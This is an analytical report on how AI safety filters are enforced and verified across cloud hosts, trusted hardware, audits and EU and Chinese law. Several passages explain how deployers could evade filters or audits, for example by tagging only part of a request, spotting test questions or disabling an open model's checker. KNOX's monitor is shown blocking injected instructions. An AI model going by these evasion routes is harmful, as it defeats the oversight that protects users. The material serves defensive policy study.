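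A Scottish start-up that works with sensitive material ran into this rule in May 2026. According to Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, the company had already loosened the filters as far as it could. They still blocked a prompt in which Bell could find nothing high-risk, even after he removed every passage that anyone might misread. Microsoft rejected the company's application for an exemption, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and said that it was not accepting applications for managed status. This is the applicant's own account of one case, but the stated reason concerned the start-up's commercial relationship with Microsoft, not the danger of its intended use. A company with a Microsoft account manager would have been eligible to apply even if it had less need for an exemption.

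When Azure's filter blocks a request, the deployer's program gets an error that identifies the category responsible. If the filter stops an answer instead, the response includes a marker with the same information. An app like one sec could use this to recognise a self-harm block and show its crisis banner, which it can't do with Apple's error.

Within the limits that Microsoft sets, one team in a company can loosen another team's filter settings. Suppose the parcel company's security team sets a model to block violent content from low severity upwards. Another team then builds an agent on that model and gives it a guardrail that blocks only high-severity violence. Under Microsoft's rules, the agent's guardrail completely replaces the model's, so the lenient threshold applies. Azure can also check an agent's tool calls and what the tools send back, though Microsoft still classes these checks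 as a preview. If the agent's guardrail omits them, nothing scans the tool calls for violence. A programmer can also replace the filter settings for a single request by naming another configuration in it. Turning off a main filter would still need approval.

Azure's filters also have gaps. They don't apply to audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, and the guardrails for agents work only on agents built in Microsoft's own agent service. Microsoft trained and tested the four main text filters on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. Customers can also rent models from Azure's wider catalogue through what Microsoft calls serverless endpoints, which don't require them to manage any machines. Microsoft lets customers disable content filtering on these models themselves, so the approval rule protects only some of the models on Azure. A developer that doesn't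 want to depend on each host's rules can attach its own classifiers wherever its model runs, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5 on several clouds.

### Bedrock: one guardrail for a whole company

Each team used to set up its own guardrail on Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts models. Large customers usually divide their use of AWS into many accounts, perhaps one for each team or product, under a single management account. Since 3 April 2026, whoever controls the management account, or has authority delegated from it, has been able to impose one guardrail on all the other accounts, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) explains.

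An administrator first creates a guardrail and saves a numbered version, which the other accounts can't alter. The administrator then writes a short policy that identifies this version, and attaches the policy to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account. Bedrock then applies the guardrail whenever one of those accounts calls a model that the policy covers. In the AWS tutorial described earlier, a deployer could remove both checks by deleting lines from its program, but deleting those lines wouldn't remove checks that head office enforces through an organisation's policy. Administrators can test that the policy works by looking at the response to a call, which includes information about the enforced guardrail, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*.

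Bedrock can apply up to three guardrails to the same request: one from the organisation, one from the account and one that the app specifies. Where two contain the same control, Bedrock uses the stricter version. Suppose the parcel company's head office filters hate speech strictly and violence loosely. The customer-service team filters hate speech loosely and violence strictly, and also bans discussion of medical advice. A request from that team's app then goes through the strict filters for both hate speech and violence, plus the ban on medical advice. Teams can add restrictions but can't remove any, which is the reverse of Azure's rule for agents.

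AWS charges for each guardrail, and the checks also count towards the usage limits of the account that made the request. Extra guardrails may add less protection than their number suggests, because all three use AWS's own filters. If the filters score a harmful message as harmless, it will get through however many times Bedrock applies them. AWS advertises that its guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images, so at least 12% gets through.

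Head office's guardrail could also skip part of the text. Bedrock lets developers tag the parts of a request that need checking, so that they don't pay to check text they already trust. If the policy follows those tags, a careless or dishonest developer could tag only the word "Hello" and leave the rest of the message unchecked. Administrators can prevent this by setting Bedrock to check everything, which is the default according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*. If the policy follows tags and a request has none, Bedrock checks the whole conversation but not the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions to the model.

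An earlier preview edition of AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) tells administrators to set the tag option to "ignore" so that accounts can't bypass the guardrail, but the sample policy directly below sets it to "honor". An administrator who copied the sample would have left accounts across the entire organisation able to bypass the guardrail.

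A mistake in the guardrail's identifier has more obvious consequences. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that an incorrect identifier makes all Bedrock calls fail across every account the policy covers. One typing error at the parcel company's head office could stop its assistants from working in every country. AWS's launch announcement lists both "non-enforcement of safeguards" and the inability to use the models as results. If every call fails, no unfiltered answer should reach anyone, so this is the safer way to fail. People waiting for parcels would still face an outage. AWS advises administrators to try a policy on a few accounts first.

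Administrators who impose a guardrail can also exclude particular models from it. They sometimes have to, because some models, such as those that convert text into numbers for searching, don't support guardrails. Calls to these models produce errors if the policy includes them. Each AWS region where the company wants enforcement also needs its own guardrail, so if an administrator forgets a region, the policy won't cover the models there.

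AWS supplies the mechanism but doesn't make customers use it. To make every customer use it, AWS would have to add a guardrail above the management account. The existing rule for combining guardrails would work well here, because customers could make AWS's minimum stricter but not weaker. However, a typo at that level could stop Bedrock from working for every customer.

Even then, the guardrail would apply automatically only to models that run on Bedrock. AWS says its guardrails also work with models hosted elsewhere, but the app itself has to send the text to the checking service. Head office's policy has no effect on a copy of Llama that the parcel company runs on its own machines, and someone would have to inspect the company's program to know whether it checks anything.

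## How to check that a deployer is really running the layer

A host that runs the layer on its own servers doesn't need to ask deployers whether they use it, but everyone else has to check. A customer or regulator who writes to the parcel company's assistant sees only the replies, and a harmless reply looks the same whether or not a filter examined it. The company could show an inspector its source code, but the inspector would still have to confirm that the program on the company's servers came from that code and that nobody has changed it since.

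Special hardware can give an outsider better evidence by signing a statement that identifies the program it is running. Without such hardware, an auditor can test whether the layer is running by sending requests it should block.

### How remote attestation works

Many processors can create a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The machine's owner can stop the program but can't read its memory or alter it while it runs. The hardware can also issue a signed statement identifying the program, a procedure called remote attestation.

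Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, apply this to safety layers. Their method relies on hashes. A hash function turns a program or text of any length into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the original produces a different string. Suppose the parcel company runs its filter in a trusted execution environment, and a customer asks whether she can post lithium batteries:

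1. When the filter program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. The program checks the customer's question, gets an answer from the model and checks that too.
3. The program computes a hash of the question and answer together and passes it to the hardware.
4. The hardware puts both hashes in a document and signs it with a key that the company can't reach.
5. The customer's software checks the signature using a certificate from the hardware maker or cloud provider. It then compares the measurement with the one it expects from the published source code, and recomputes the hash of the question and answer.

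The measurement would be wrong if the company had deleted the filter, and the other hash would be wrong if it had changed the answer afterwards. The company can't forge a document with the right hashes because it doesn't have the signing key.

The customer also needs a reliable way to get from source code to the expected measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a report on running AI models in trusted execution environments, recommends a fully reproducible build process, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical program. Few customers would compile it themselves, but if every company had to use the same layer, a regulator could compile it once and publish the measurement.

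Regulators would still have to deal with different kinds of hardware, and each platform has its own attestation format. One existing verification program treats the same Intel technology as two platforms, depending on whether it runs on Microsoft's cloud. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending the checking software along with the attestation and running it in a sealed-off environment. Verifiers would no longer need to write code for each platform, but they would still have to decide whose checking software to trust.

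### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built their system for deployers who want to prove to users that they run a particular filter. A wrapper program contains an open-source filter and its settings, and all of the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper. The hardware measures the wrapper before it loads the agent, so users can verify the filter without seeing the deployer's private instructions to the model. Since the measurement covers the settings, a deployer couldn't install the filter and secretly turn it off.

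The researchers tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can chat on platforms such as Telegram. They ran it in AWS's version of a trusted execution environment and simulated tampering by changing a line of the filter's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times. Verification failed every time, as it should have. These tests show that the hashes and signatures work, but a dishonest deployer would be more likely to leave the wrapper alone and try to fool the filter inside it.

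The trusted environment made the filters and the agent 25 to 38 percent slower, mainly because of encryption and the extra steps needed to reach the network. A check by Llama Guard 3 took 547 milliseconds instead of 421, and an answer took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and verifying it added about 5. Based on these averages, a customer would wait about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5.

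The server cost $0.192 per hour instead of $0.0104. This is 18.5 times as much, but still only about $140 a month, up from about $8. Most of the increase comes from renting a larger machine, because the filter and all its supporting software have to fit in protected memory. A company that already rents large servers would see a smaller increase.

The classifier ran outside the trusted environment. The wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting models. The attestation shows that the wrapper was programmed to request a verdict from that service and apply it, but not that the real Llama Guard 3 produced the verdict. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such outside services.

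They also warn against presenting proof that a filter ran as proof that an answer is safe. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 percent of unsafe examples, and 41 percent of the examples it flagged were harmless. Because the filter is open source, a dishonest deployer can also test harmful wording privately until some gets through. A financial news agent could then give misleading advice with a valid attestation.

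Another risk comes from the deployer's agent, which the hardware doesn't measure. If the agent can run commands inside the trusted environment, it might disable the filter after the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the deployer's part to text instructions that can't run as code, which would exclude deployers who need to add their own code.

Even a perfect attestation only helps if someone asks for it. In the researchers' Telegram demonstration, users can request one during the chat. A customer who worries about bad advice has a reason to ask, but one who wants help making a weapon would prefer that the filter be missing. A regulator could pose as a customer and request an attestation, but it would only cover the regulator's own conversation, so the company could still run an unfiltered copy of the assistant for everyone else.

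### A design for regulators

The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up "regulatory sandboxes", where companies test AI systems under supervision before releasing them. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes running these tests in trusted execution environments. Several regulators could then verify what an agent did without seeing the model's weights or relying on the company's account.

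KNOX uses one model to plan and another to act. The planner reads the user's request and lists the expected tool calls in order. The second model reads outside material, such as emails and web pages, which may contain planted instructions. A monitor compares every tool call with the plan. If a customer asks the parcel assistant to change a delivery date, the plan might be to look up the order and then change the date. If text planted in a delivery note causes the second model to try to change the address instead, the monitor blocks the call.

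KNOX records each step in a log that nobody can edit unnoticed. Each entry gets a value that depends on the one before:

c(i) = Hash(c(i−1), i, m(i))

Here m(i) is a hash of what happened at step i. Deleting or changing an entry changes every later value, so the hardware can attest to the order and contents of the whole log by signing the last value. The hardware also signs a hash of the log's structure, which matters when several agents work in parallel.

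The comparison with the plan made no mistakes in the researchers' tests on simulated versions of 40 applications such as Gmail and Slack. Deciding whether an agent may disclose personal data is harder, so KNOX uses another language model to apply European privacy law or American health privacy law. Depending on which model was acting as the agent, KNOX blocked 82 to 100 percent of illegal disclosures and allowed 90 to 96 percent of legal ones. An attestation would show which model made these decisions, but not whether they were right.

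KNOX added less than 1 percent to running time, not counting the overhead of the trusted environment itself. Duddu and colleagues put that overhead at under 7 percent, citing earlier benchmarks. Jin and colleagues' figure of 25 to 38 percent includes this overhead and comes from different hardware, so the higher figure doesn't show that their design is less efficient.

The security claims rest on the generous assumption that an attacker can tamper with what the agent reads but can't physically touch the machine. Duddu and colleagues also acknowledge that someone controlling the server might infer secrets from timing and other side effects of the computation.

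KNOX also relies on filters in the operating system, because some forbidden actions happen inside a tool, where the monitor can't detect them. In a test of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74 percent of forbidden actions, and the monitor and filters together prevented all of them. But the hardware's signed statement doesn't directly show that the filters were installed. Duddu and colleagues explain how to add this evidence but leave doing so for future work.

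KNOX would also need changes before it could check deployers in everyday use. It blocks any unplanned action, including useful ones. That is acceptable in a sandbox, where regulators want to know how often an agent departs from its plan, but it could make a working assistant very frustrating to use. A company that passed the test could also release a different system afterward unless someone kept asking for attestations.

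### Unlocking the model only where the layer runs

A stronger arrangement would make the model unusable without the layer. The developer would give deployers only encrypted weights and release the key only to machines running the approved program.

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025), which introduces Anthropic's report with Pattern Labs, an AI security company, describes the necessary machinery. Anthropic's main aims are to prevent theft of its weights and keep users' data private. A keyserver holds the key that decrypts the weights. A small program called a loader starts in a trusted execution environment and sends the keyserver an attestation that includes a new public key. If the measurement in the attestation matches an approved one, the keyserver encrypts the weights' key with the public key and sends it back. Only the loader can decrypt it, so the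 weights are readable only inside the trusted environment.

If the measured program also contained the safety layer, deleting the layer would change the measurement, and the keyserver would withhold the key. The developer could also retire an old version of the layer by removing its measurement from the approved list. Deployers would then have to upgrade before they next started the model.

Anthropic mentions something similar as a possible future safeguard, "requiring a signature from a safety classifier in order to run inference" (inference means running the model). Anthropic calls the work an early sketch and says it is too soon to predict what it might offer.

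The best place for the layer is not obvious. Anthropic keeps the loader small and leaves most of the software that serves the model outside it, where engineers can change it often without weakening security. If the safety layer were also outside, the measurement wouldn't show whether it was running. Putting the layer in the loader would solve this, but every update to the layer would then need a new approved measurement. With the signature method, the classifier could stay outside and the loader would reject any request the classifier hadn't signed. Because this covers only requests, the loader would also have to hold each answer until a classifier approved it.

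Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that developers could use such a system to run models on customers' premises without sharing the weights. The parcel company could then run a closed model in its own building without being able to remove the filter. But it would also have physical access to the machine, and Duddu and colleagues cite recent attacks that extract secrets from trusted environments by tapping the connection to the computer's memory. They say manufacturers still need to defend against these attacks. A deployer can't easily get near the hardware in a cloud data centre, but there the host could enforce the layer without such a system.

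An attacker could also target the keyserver. If the key is in the developer's cloud account, anyone who takes over an administrator's login can change the rules and decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest running the key service on the developer's own machine or inside the trusted environment, though both are harder to build.

The slowdown from trusted execution seems manageable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model on an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip that supports trusted execution. With 64 simultaneous requests, the trusted environment reduced output by about 3 percent, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With only one request, the reduction was 15 percent. A busy service would be closer to 3 percent, although larger models that need several chips might behave differently.

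Companies already use trusted hardware commercially to protect privacy. Google Cloud says it is extending Apple's Private Cloud Compute to its own servers using Intel's and NVIDIA's versions of this hardware. But trusted hardware doesn't automatically let outsiders check anything. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open system of this type, says the assurances of Google's own Private AI Compute are difficult to verify.

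Cryptography could in principle replace the special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret parts. But producing one for each answer would slow a model by several orders of magnitude, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

### Auditing with test requests

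An auditor can check more simply by sending the assistant requests that the layer should block. Suppose the parcel company skips the layer on a random 5 percent of its traffic. Each test has a 95 percent chance of going through the layer, so the chance that 60 tests all go through it is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. An auditor who runs 60 tests will therefore catch the company about 95 percent of the time. In general, if the company skips the layer on a share q of its traffic, an auditor who runs n tests will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n.

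This assumes that the auditor can tell when a test has skipped the layer. Often the model itself will refuse the request, as Llama 3 did when AWS asked it about hacking, so the customer gets a refusal whether or not the layer ran. If the model refuses four out of five test requests, only 1 percent of the tests would expose a company that skips the layer on 5 percent of traffic, and sixty tests would catch it only 45 percent of the time.

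| Traffic that skips the layer | Test requests the model would refuse anyway | Tests needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 59 |
| 5% | 4 in 5 | 299 |
| 1% | None | 299 |
| 1% | 4 in 5 | 1,497 |

Auditors could look for requests that the layer blocks but the model answers. They would first have to run each request through their own copy of the layer, because a request that the layer misses would make an honest company look guilty. This check is much easier if every company must use the same layer with the same settings. If companies choose their own filters, an answer to a forbidden question might only mean that the company's filter is looser.

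A separate error code for blocked requests, like Azure's, would also help auditors distinguish the layer's decisions from the model's refusals. But the deployer controls what customers see, so a dishonest deployer could show the code whenever the model refused.

Dishonest deployers may also recognise the tests. Cai and colleagues studied hosts that secretly replace the model a customer pays for with a cheaper one. Such a host could pass every audit by detecting familiar test questions and sending only those to the real model. A deployer could do the same with a safety layer, or skip the layer only for certain customers. If the parcel company turns the layer off for business accounts and the auditor doesn't have one, even thousands of tests won't reveal that.

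Auditors need new questions and accounts that look like those of ordinary customers. They may also need legal authority, since asking an assistant for weapon instructions probably breaks its terms of use.

Detection is much harder when auditors have to rely on subtle differences in the text. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test that detects replaced models by checking for answers the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees to the host. When a host used another model for 10 percent of answers, the test caught it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. But when the replacement was the model's previous version and the answers were short, the test caught the host only 33 percent of the time. That fell to 9 percent when the host replaced only 5 percent of answers.

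The method also flags some honest changes as cheating. It flagged a host that openly added its own standing instructions in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with longer ones. Deployers routinely add such instructions, so a similar test for missing filters could wrongly flag many of them. A full answer to a forbidden request is much clearer evidence that a filter is missing.

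Despite their weaknesses, test requests show what reaches the customer. A prototype of Anthropic's classifiers had a bug that kept sending harmful text after the classifier had flagged it. Test requests could have exposed this bug, but attestation would have confirmed that the approved program was running, because the bug was part of that program.

### When the weights are already public

A keyserver can't protect weights that anyone can download, and deployers of open-weight models can leave out the developer's filter. The image generator Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, came with a safety checker that screened finished images, but users could disable it with a small change to the code. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) notes that unless the model itself contains technical safeguards, legal agreements are the only barrier to misuse.

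Attestation can still help honest deployers. Jin and colleagues' design doesn't need the developer's cooperation, so a company could use it to prove that it runs a filter on an open model. Business customers or regulators could require this proof and treat its absence as a violation. This could work for a parcel company with a public website, but not for someone who runs the model privately at home.

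Hosts can also put a layer in front of the open models they rent out. Deployers could avoid it by moving to their own servers, but that costs money and takes some expertise, so a company that only finds the layer annoying might not bother.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could also release the model in a more restricted form, either locked to particular hardware or split so that users run one part and the developer runs the rest. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that these aren't open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. Restricted releases could still give the developer time to watch for misuse before a full release. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes making the restriction permanent, using trusted hardware to tie licensed weights to one device.

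*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that hardware could help govern open models, and that trusted execution environments already provide some of the necessary functions, or nearly do. But a trusted environment only proves what runs inside it. To stop people running open models without a filter, chips would have to reject unapproved programs, which would restrict computer owners far more than a rule requiring safety layers would.

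The remaining option is to build safeguards into the model itself. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers of open models to do this, but describes the available methods as early-stage and technically demanding. Every copy of the weights would include these safeguards and any flaws in them.

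## What the law requires now, and what a mandate would need

Suppose a legislature wants to keep the parcel company's assistant from explaining how to make a bomb. It could require a result, such as refusing 95 percent of a set of dangerous questions, and let the company choose the method. It could require a process, such as assessing risk and reporting serious incidents. Or it could require a component, such as a filter that checks every answer.

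Companies can satisfy any of these rules without making customers much safer. They can prepare for the test questions and do worse on other questions, complete the paperwork and change nothing, or install a filter and ignore what it flags.

The EU's AI Act, as first adopted in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), mostly requires processes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026 to add a ban that depends on results. A Chinese national standard, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), goes further towards requiring components. None of these texts requires companies to share one particular safety layer.

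| Rule | What it demands | Kind of demand | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers follow the instructions for high-risk systems | Process, or a component if the instructions name one | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Model developers document their models and, for the most powerful ones, reduce risks | Process | August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 5, new ban | Image, video and audio tools reliably prevent certain sexual material | Result | December 2026 |
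| Chinese standard, output tests | At least 90 percent of sampled answers are acceptable | Result | November 2025 |
| Chinese standard, input checks and on-device module | Services run filters of a given type | Component | November 2025 |

### What "safety component" means for a filter

A filter that counts as a "safety component" under the AI Act may have to meet extra requirements, but that classification doesn't mean anyone has to install it. Under Article 6, an AI system is "high-risk" if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as toys or lifts, and the product needs approval from an outside body. The system must then meet requirements on accuracy, risk management and record-keeping.

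A talking teddy bear might have a filter to stop it from telling children to swallow batteries. Because the filter is meant to prevent a risk to health, it could be a safety component, which would bring extra duties. A manufacturer that left out the filter to avoid those duties might still face them, because the amended Article 6 also covers AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, which could include the bear's chat system itself.

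The amendment excludes AI systems used only for convenience, user assistance or efficiency.

### Could a supplier's instructions make a layer compulsory?

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures to use them in accordance with the supplier's instructions. Suppose the parcel company buys a system that ranks applicants for driving jobs, which the Act lists as a high-risk use, and the supplier's instructions require customers to keep the included safety layer on at its original settings. If the company switches the layer off, it probably breaches Article 26, for which the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A supplier could make a safety layer legally compulsory in this way even though the Act doesn't mention one.

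The amendment postponed Article 26 until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A supplier that has put a system on the market by the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new obligations until it significantly changes the design.

Article 26 also wouldn't cover many of the companies that most need a safety layer. An assistant that tracks parcels, for example, isn't normally high-risk. A company that builds a high-risk system under its own name is the provider, so it writes the instructions instead of following someone else's. The article matters most for finished systems, whose suppliers could often build in a layer that customers can't switch off. Different suppliers could also require different layers.

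Under Article 25, a company can become a provider by changing how it uses a system, as the parcel company would if it made a general-purpose chatbot rank job applicants. The original provider would then have to supply documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components. A firm that sold a filter for the hiring system would have to agree with the provider on what information and technical access to give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is itself a general-purpose AI model. Such an agreement would help a provider judge a filter, but it wouldn't require the provider to use one.

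Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. The parcel company should therefore learn about its model's weaknesses, but the article doesn't require it to do anything about them. Article 55 requires developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, to test those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer could choose to reduce a risk by putting every customer behind the same filter, as some hosts already do, but that would be the developer's decision. The July amendment left Articles 26, 53 and 55 unchanged.

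Article 40, on harmonised standards, may be the closest EU law comes to prescribing a common layer. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Even if a standard described a safety layer in detail, companies could still choose another method and prove that it works.

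Certain product laws let manufacturers skip an outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can skip it only if it also applies standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. If one of those standards described a filter, the manufacturer would have to install the filter or pay for an outside assessment.

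### The ban on intimate-imagery systems

On 2 December 2026 the EU began banning AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers video and audio.

An app designed to make such material is illegal whatever filters it has. The European Union also prohibits putting a general image tool on the market if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to reliably prevent users from making the banned material and to correct reported misuse. This second prohibition applies only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material without significant technical modification.

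A provider can choose among several measures. The amendment's introduction mentions cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. It describes measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A separate layer is therefore one way to comply, and may become the usual way if companies follow their lawyers' advice. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* recommends that providers prioritise input and output classifiers and the filtering of training data.

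Companies that only use an image tool have a much lighter duty, because the ban covers users only when they set out to make the prohibited material. If the parcel company uses a tool without safeguards to make pictures of delivery vans, it breaks no rule, even if the tool's provider does. But a start-up that builds its own photo app on a downloaded model is a provider and must have safeguards.

It isn't clear whether a removable filter is enough for a downloadable model. Users could disable Stable Diffusion's safety checker with a small change to its code, which would be hard to call a significant technical modification. A provider that relied on such a checker alone would therefore take a legal risk. However, under the amendment, what corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system, including whether it is released as open source.

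While legislators were still negotiating, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that open-source providers and others who take appropriate precautions shouldn't be liable for misuse or jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards). The final text partly adopts this position, but a provider that learns of a jailbreak may have to respond to it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

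National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a report by Politico, cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular websites for "undressing" people were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed bodies to supervise the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline.

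One day is too little evidence to conclude that the ban will fail. But requiring a safety layer would do little about these websites, because their operators want to produce what the layer would block. On the first day, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they stop "nudification" apps from spreading through their app stores, search engine and social networks.

### China's standard

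China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. It defines a service provider as any organisation or individual that offers generative AI to the public through a chat window, a programming interface or similar means. If a parcel company ran a public assistant on a model rented from another firm, both companies would count as service providers. The standard has no shorter list of duties for companies that build on someone else's model.

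Some of the requirements specify results. The standard lists 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must contain none of them. This test applies to the model's original output, before any other processing, so a company that rents a badly trained model can't pass by filtering its answers. A company needs both a safety-trained model and separate filters, which the standard treats as complementary.

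Under the suggested test method, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The assessor samples at least 300 questions of each type. With a sample of 300, a model could fail to refuse 15 dangerous questions and still pass, and a model that normally refuses only 93 percent would pass by luck about one time in ten.

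Other requirements prescribe a type of component. Providers must use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type, and must announce that they will suspend service or take other measures against people who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material. For models that run on a phone or other device, providers must include a security module that reviews the model's answers, keeps logs and updates its list of keywords whenever the device is online. The standard does not require services on remote servers to screen each answer in this way.

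Companies can still comply by using different filters. The suggested method calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, but it doesn't supply the keywords or questions. The on-device requirement applies to service providers, so it does little about a person who downloads open weights for private use.

It is unclear how binding these requirements are. A Chinese standards catalogue lists *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) as a "recommended" standard, which companies are normally free to ignore. However, the standard's introduction says it supports the registration of AI services that can shape public opinion, so a company that needs to register may have little choice but to follow it. CSET doubts that authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

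### Why name a component at all?

The best reason for a mandate is that many deployers can't judge safety measures for themselves. The start-up with the photo app has to decide which safeguards match the state of the art, although it may employ nobody who follows the research. If the law named a filter and its settings, the start-up would know what to install. A voluntary harmonised standard could give it the same certainty, but only if it knew about the standard and wanted to follow it. A mandate would therefore make the most difference to companies that don't know about the standard or haven't bothered to follow it.

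A common component would also reduce the work of testing. Suppose 2,000 companies run assistants and an assessor reads 1,000 answers from each, as in China's manual test, for a total of 2 million answers. If all the companies used the same layer, an assessor could test it once with 1,000 answers. The assessor would still need to check that each company really runs it, which might take 299 test requests per company, as in one of the auditing examples above. The total would fall by 70 percent, to about 599,000 answers and requests. The company checks are also easier than reading answers, since software can compare each response with the verdict the layer should have given.

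These savings apply only to what the common layer checks. A good filter doesn't make the underlying model safe, a point reflected in the Chinese standard. Someone would also have to examine the rules that only the deployer can write, such as a rule against letting a customer redirect another person's package.

### Writing the standard and keeping it current

A mandated component could soon be out of date, because attackers can share a new jailbreak within hours and legislators work slowly. Standards can also be late. The EU delayed its rules on listed high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, and gave the late arrival of standards as one reason.

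Legislators could avoid some of this by leaving the component's details out of the statute. They would decide which harms the component must address and how many errors of each type it may make. A technical body would choose the test questions, approve new versions and withdraw old ones. China's weekly and monthly updates similarly change the keywords and questions without changing the standard.

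Fast updates are risky for deployers. If a change to a common layer blocked harmless requests, as one app maker suspected Apple's guardrails of doing, it could break thousands of products at once. The technical body could publish ordinary updates in advance so deployers could test them. It would need a faster procedure for a serious jailbreak, perhaps an immediate update with a required review within a few weeks.

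The body would also need staff who understand attacks, and many of those people work for AI companies. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft China's standard. Their involvement probably made the requirements more practical, but it also gave them a chance to favour methods they already used. A body that chose the filter for a whole market would face much stronger lobbying. It could consult suppliers without letting them vote on which products to approve.

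### Certification without a protected supplier

If the law named one company's product, that company's customers couldn't switch to another. The company could raise its price or neglect the product, and a competitor with a better classifier would have no buyers.

To prevent this, the technical body could certify any layer that passed its tests, and deployers could choose among them on price, speed and quality. This would weaken the original case for a common component, because ten certified layers would need ten sets of tests and would make different mistakes, but testing ten layers is still far less work than testing thousands of private arrangements. Alternatively, there could be a free public layer that any company may use, with certified alternatives for those that want something better. If the public layer's weights were published, though, attackers could practise against it in private.

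Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed parts of such a system. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Both bills covered AI systems in general rather than a common filter. Private certifiers could provide expertise that a government lacks, but a certifier paid by the companies it examines has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning certifiers itself and retesting some of the products they approve.

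Certification would have to cover the layer's settings as well as its software. A regulator would also have to check each installation, using both test requests and remote attestation. The payment card industry, among others, also certifies security products and then has to deal with how companies install them.

A mandate would need a rule for whether a certificate still holds after an update. Repeating the full certification every time would delay urgent fixes, but if updates never required recertification, a supplier could replace the certified product with one that the assessors never examined. A workable compromise is to test every version automatically and repeat the full assessment after major changes. The Chinese standard also calls for a new internal assessment after important model updates.

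### Exemptions, appeals and lawful speech

Governments could use a compulsory safety component to suppress lawful speech. China's list of risks includes terrorism and obscenity, but also "harming the national image". Once every service has a filter that updates automatically, a government could add a forbidden subject with little effort, and people may not know the list has changed.

The EU's intimate-imagery ban is much narrower. It covers realistic depictions of identifiable people and excludes cartoonish bodies, consensual images and many medical uses. The EU acknowledged that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and defended the interference as proportionate. A component mandate could follow this approach by listing a few serious harms in the statute and requiring new legislation to add more. A future legislature might still extend the list, but it would have to do so publicly.

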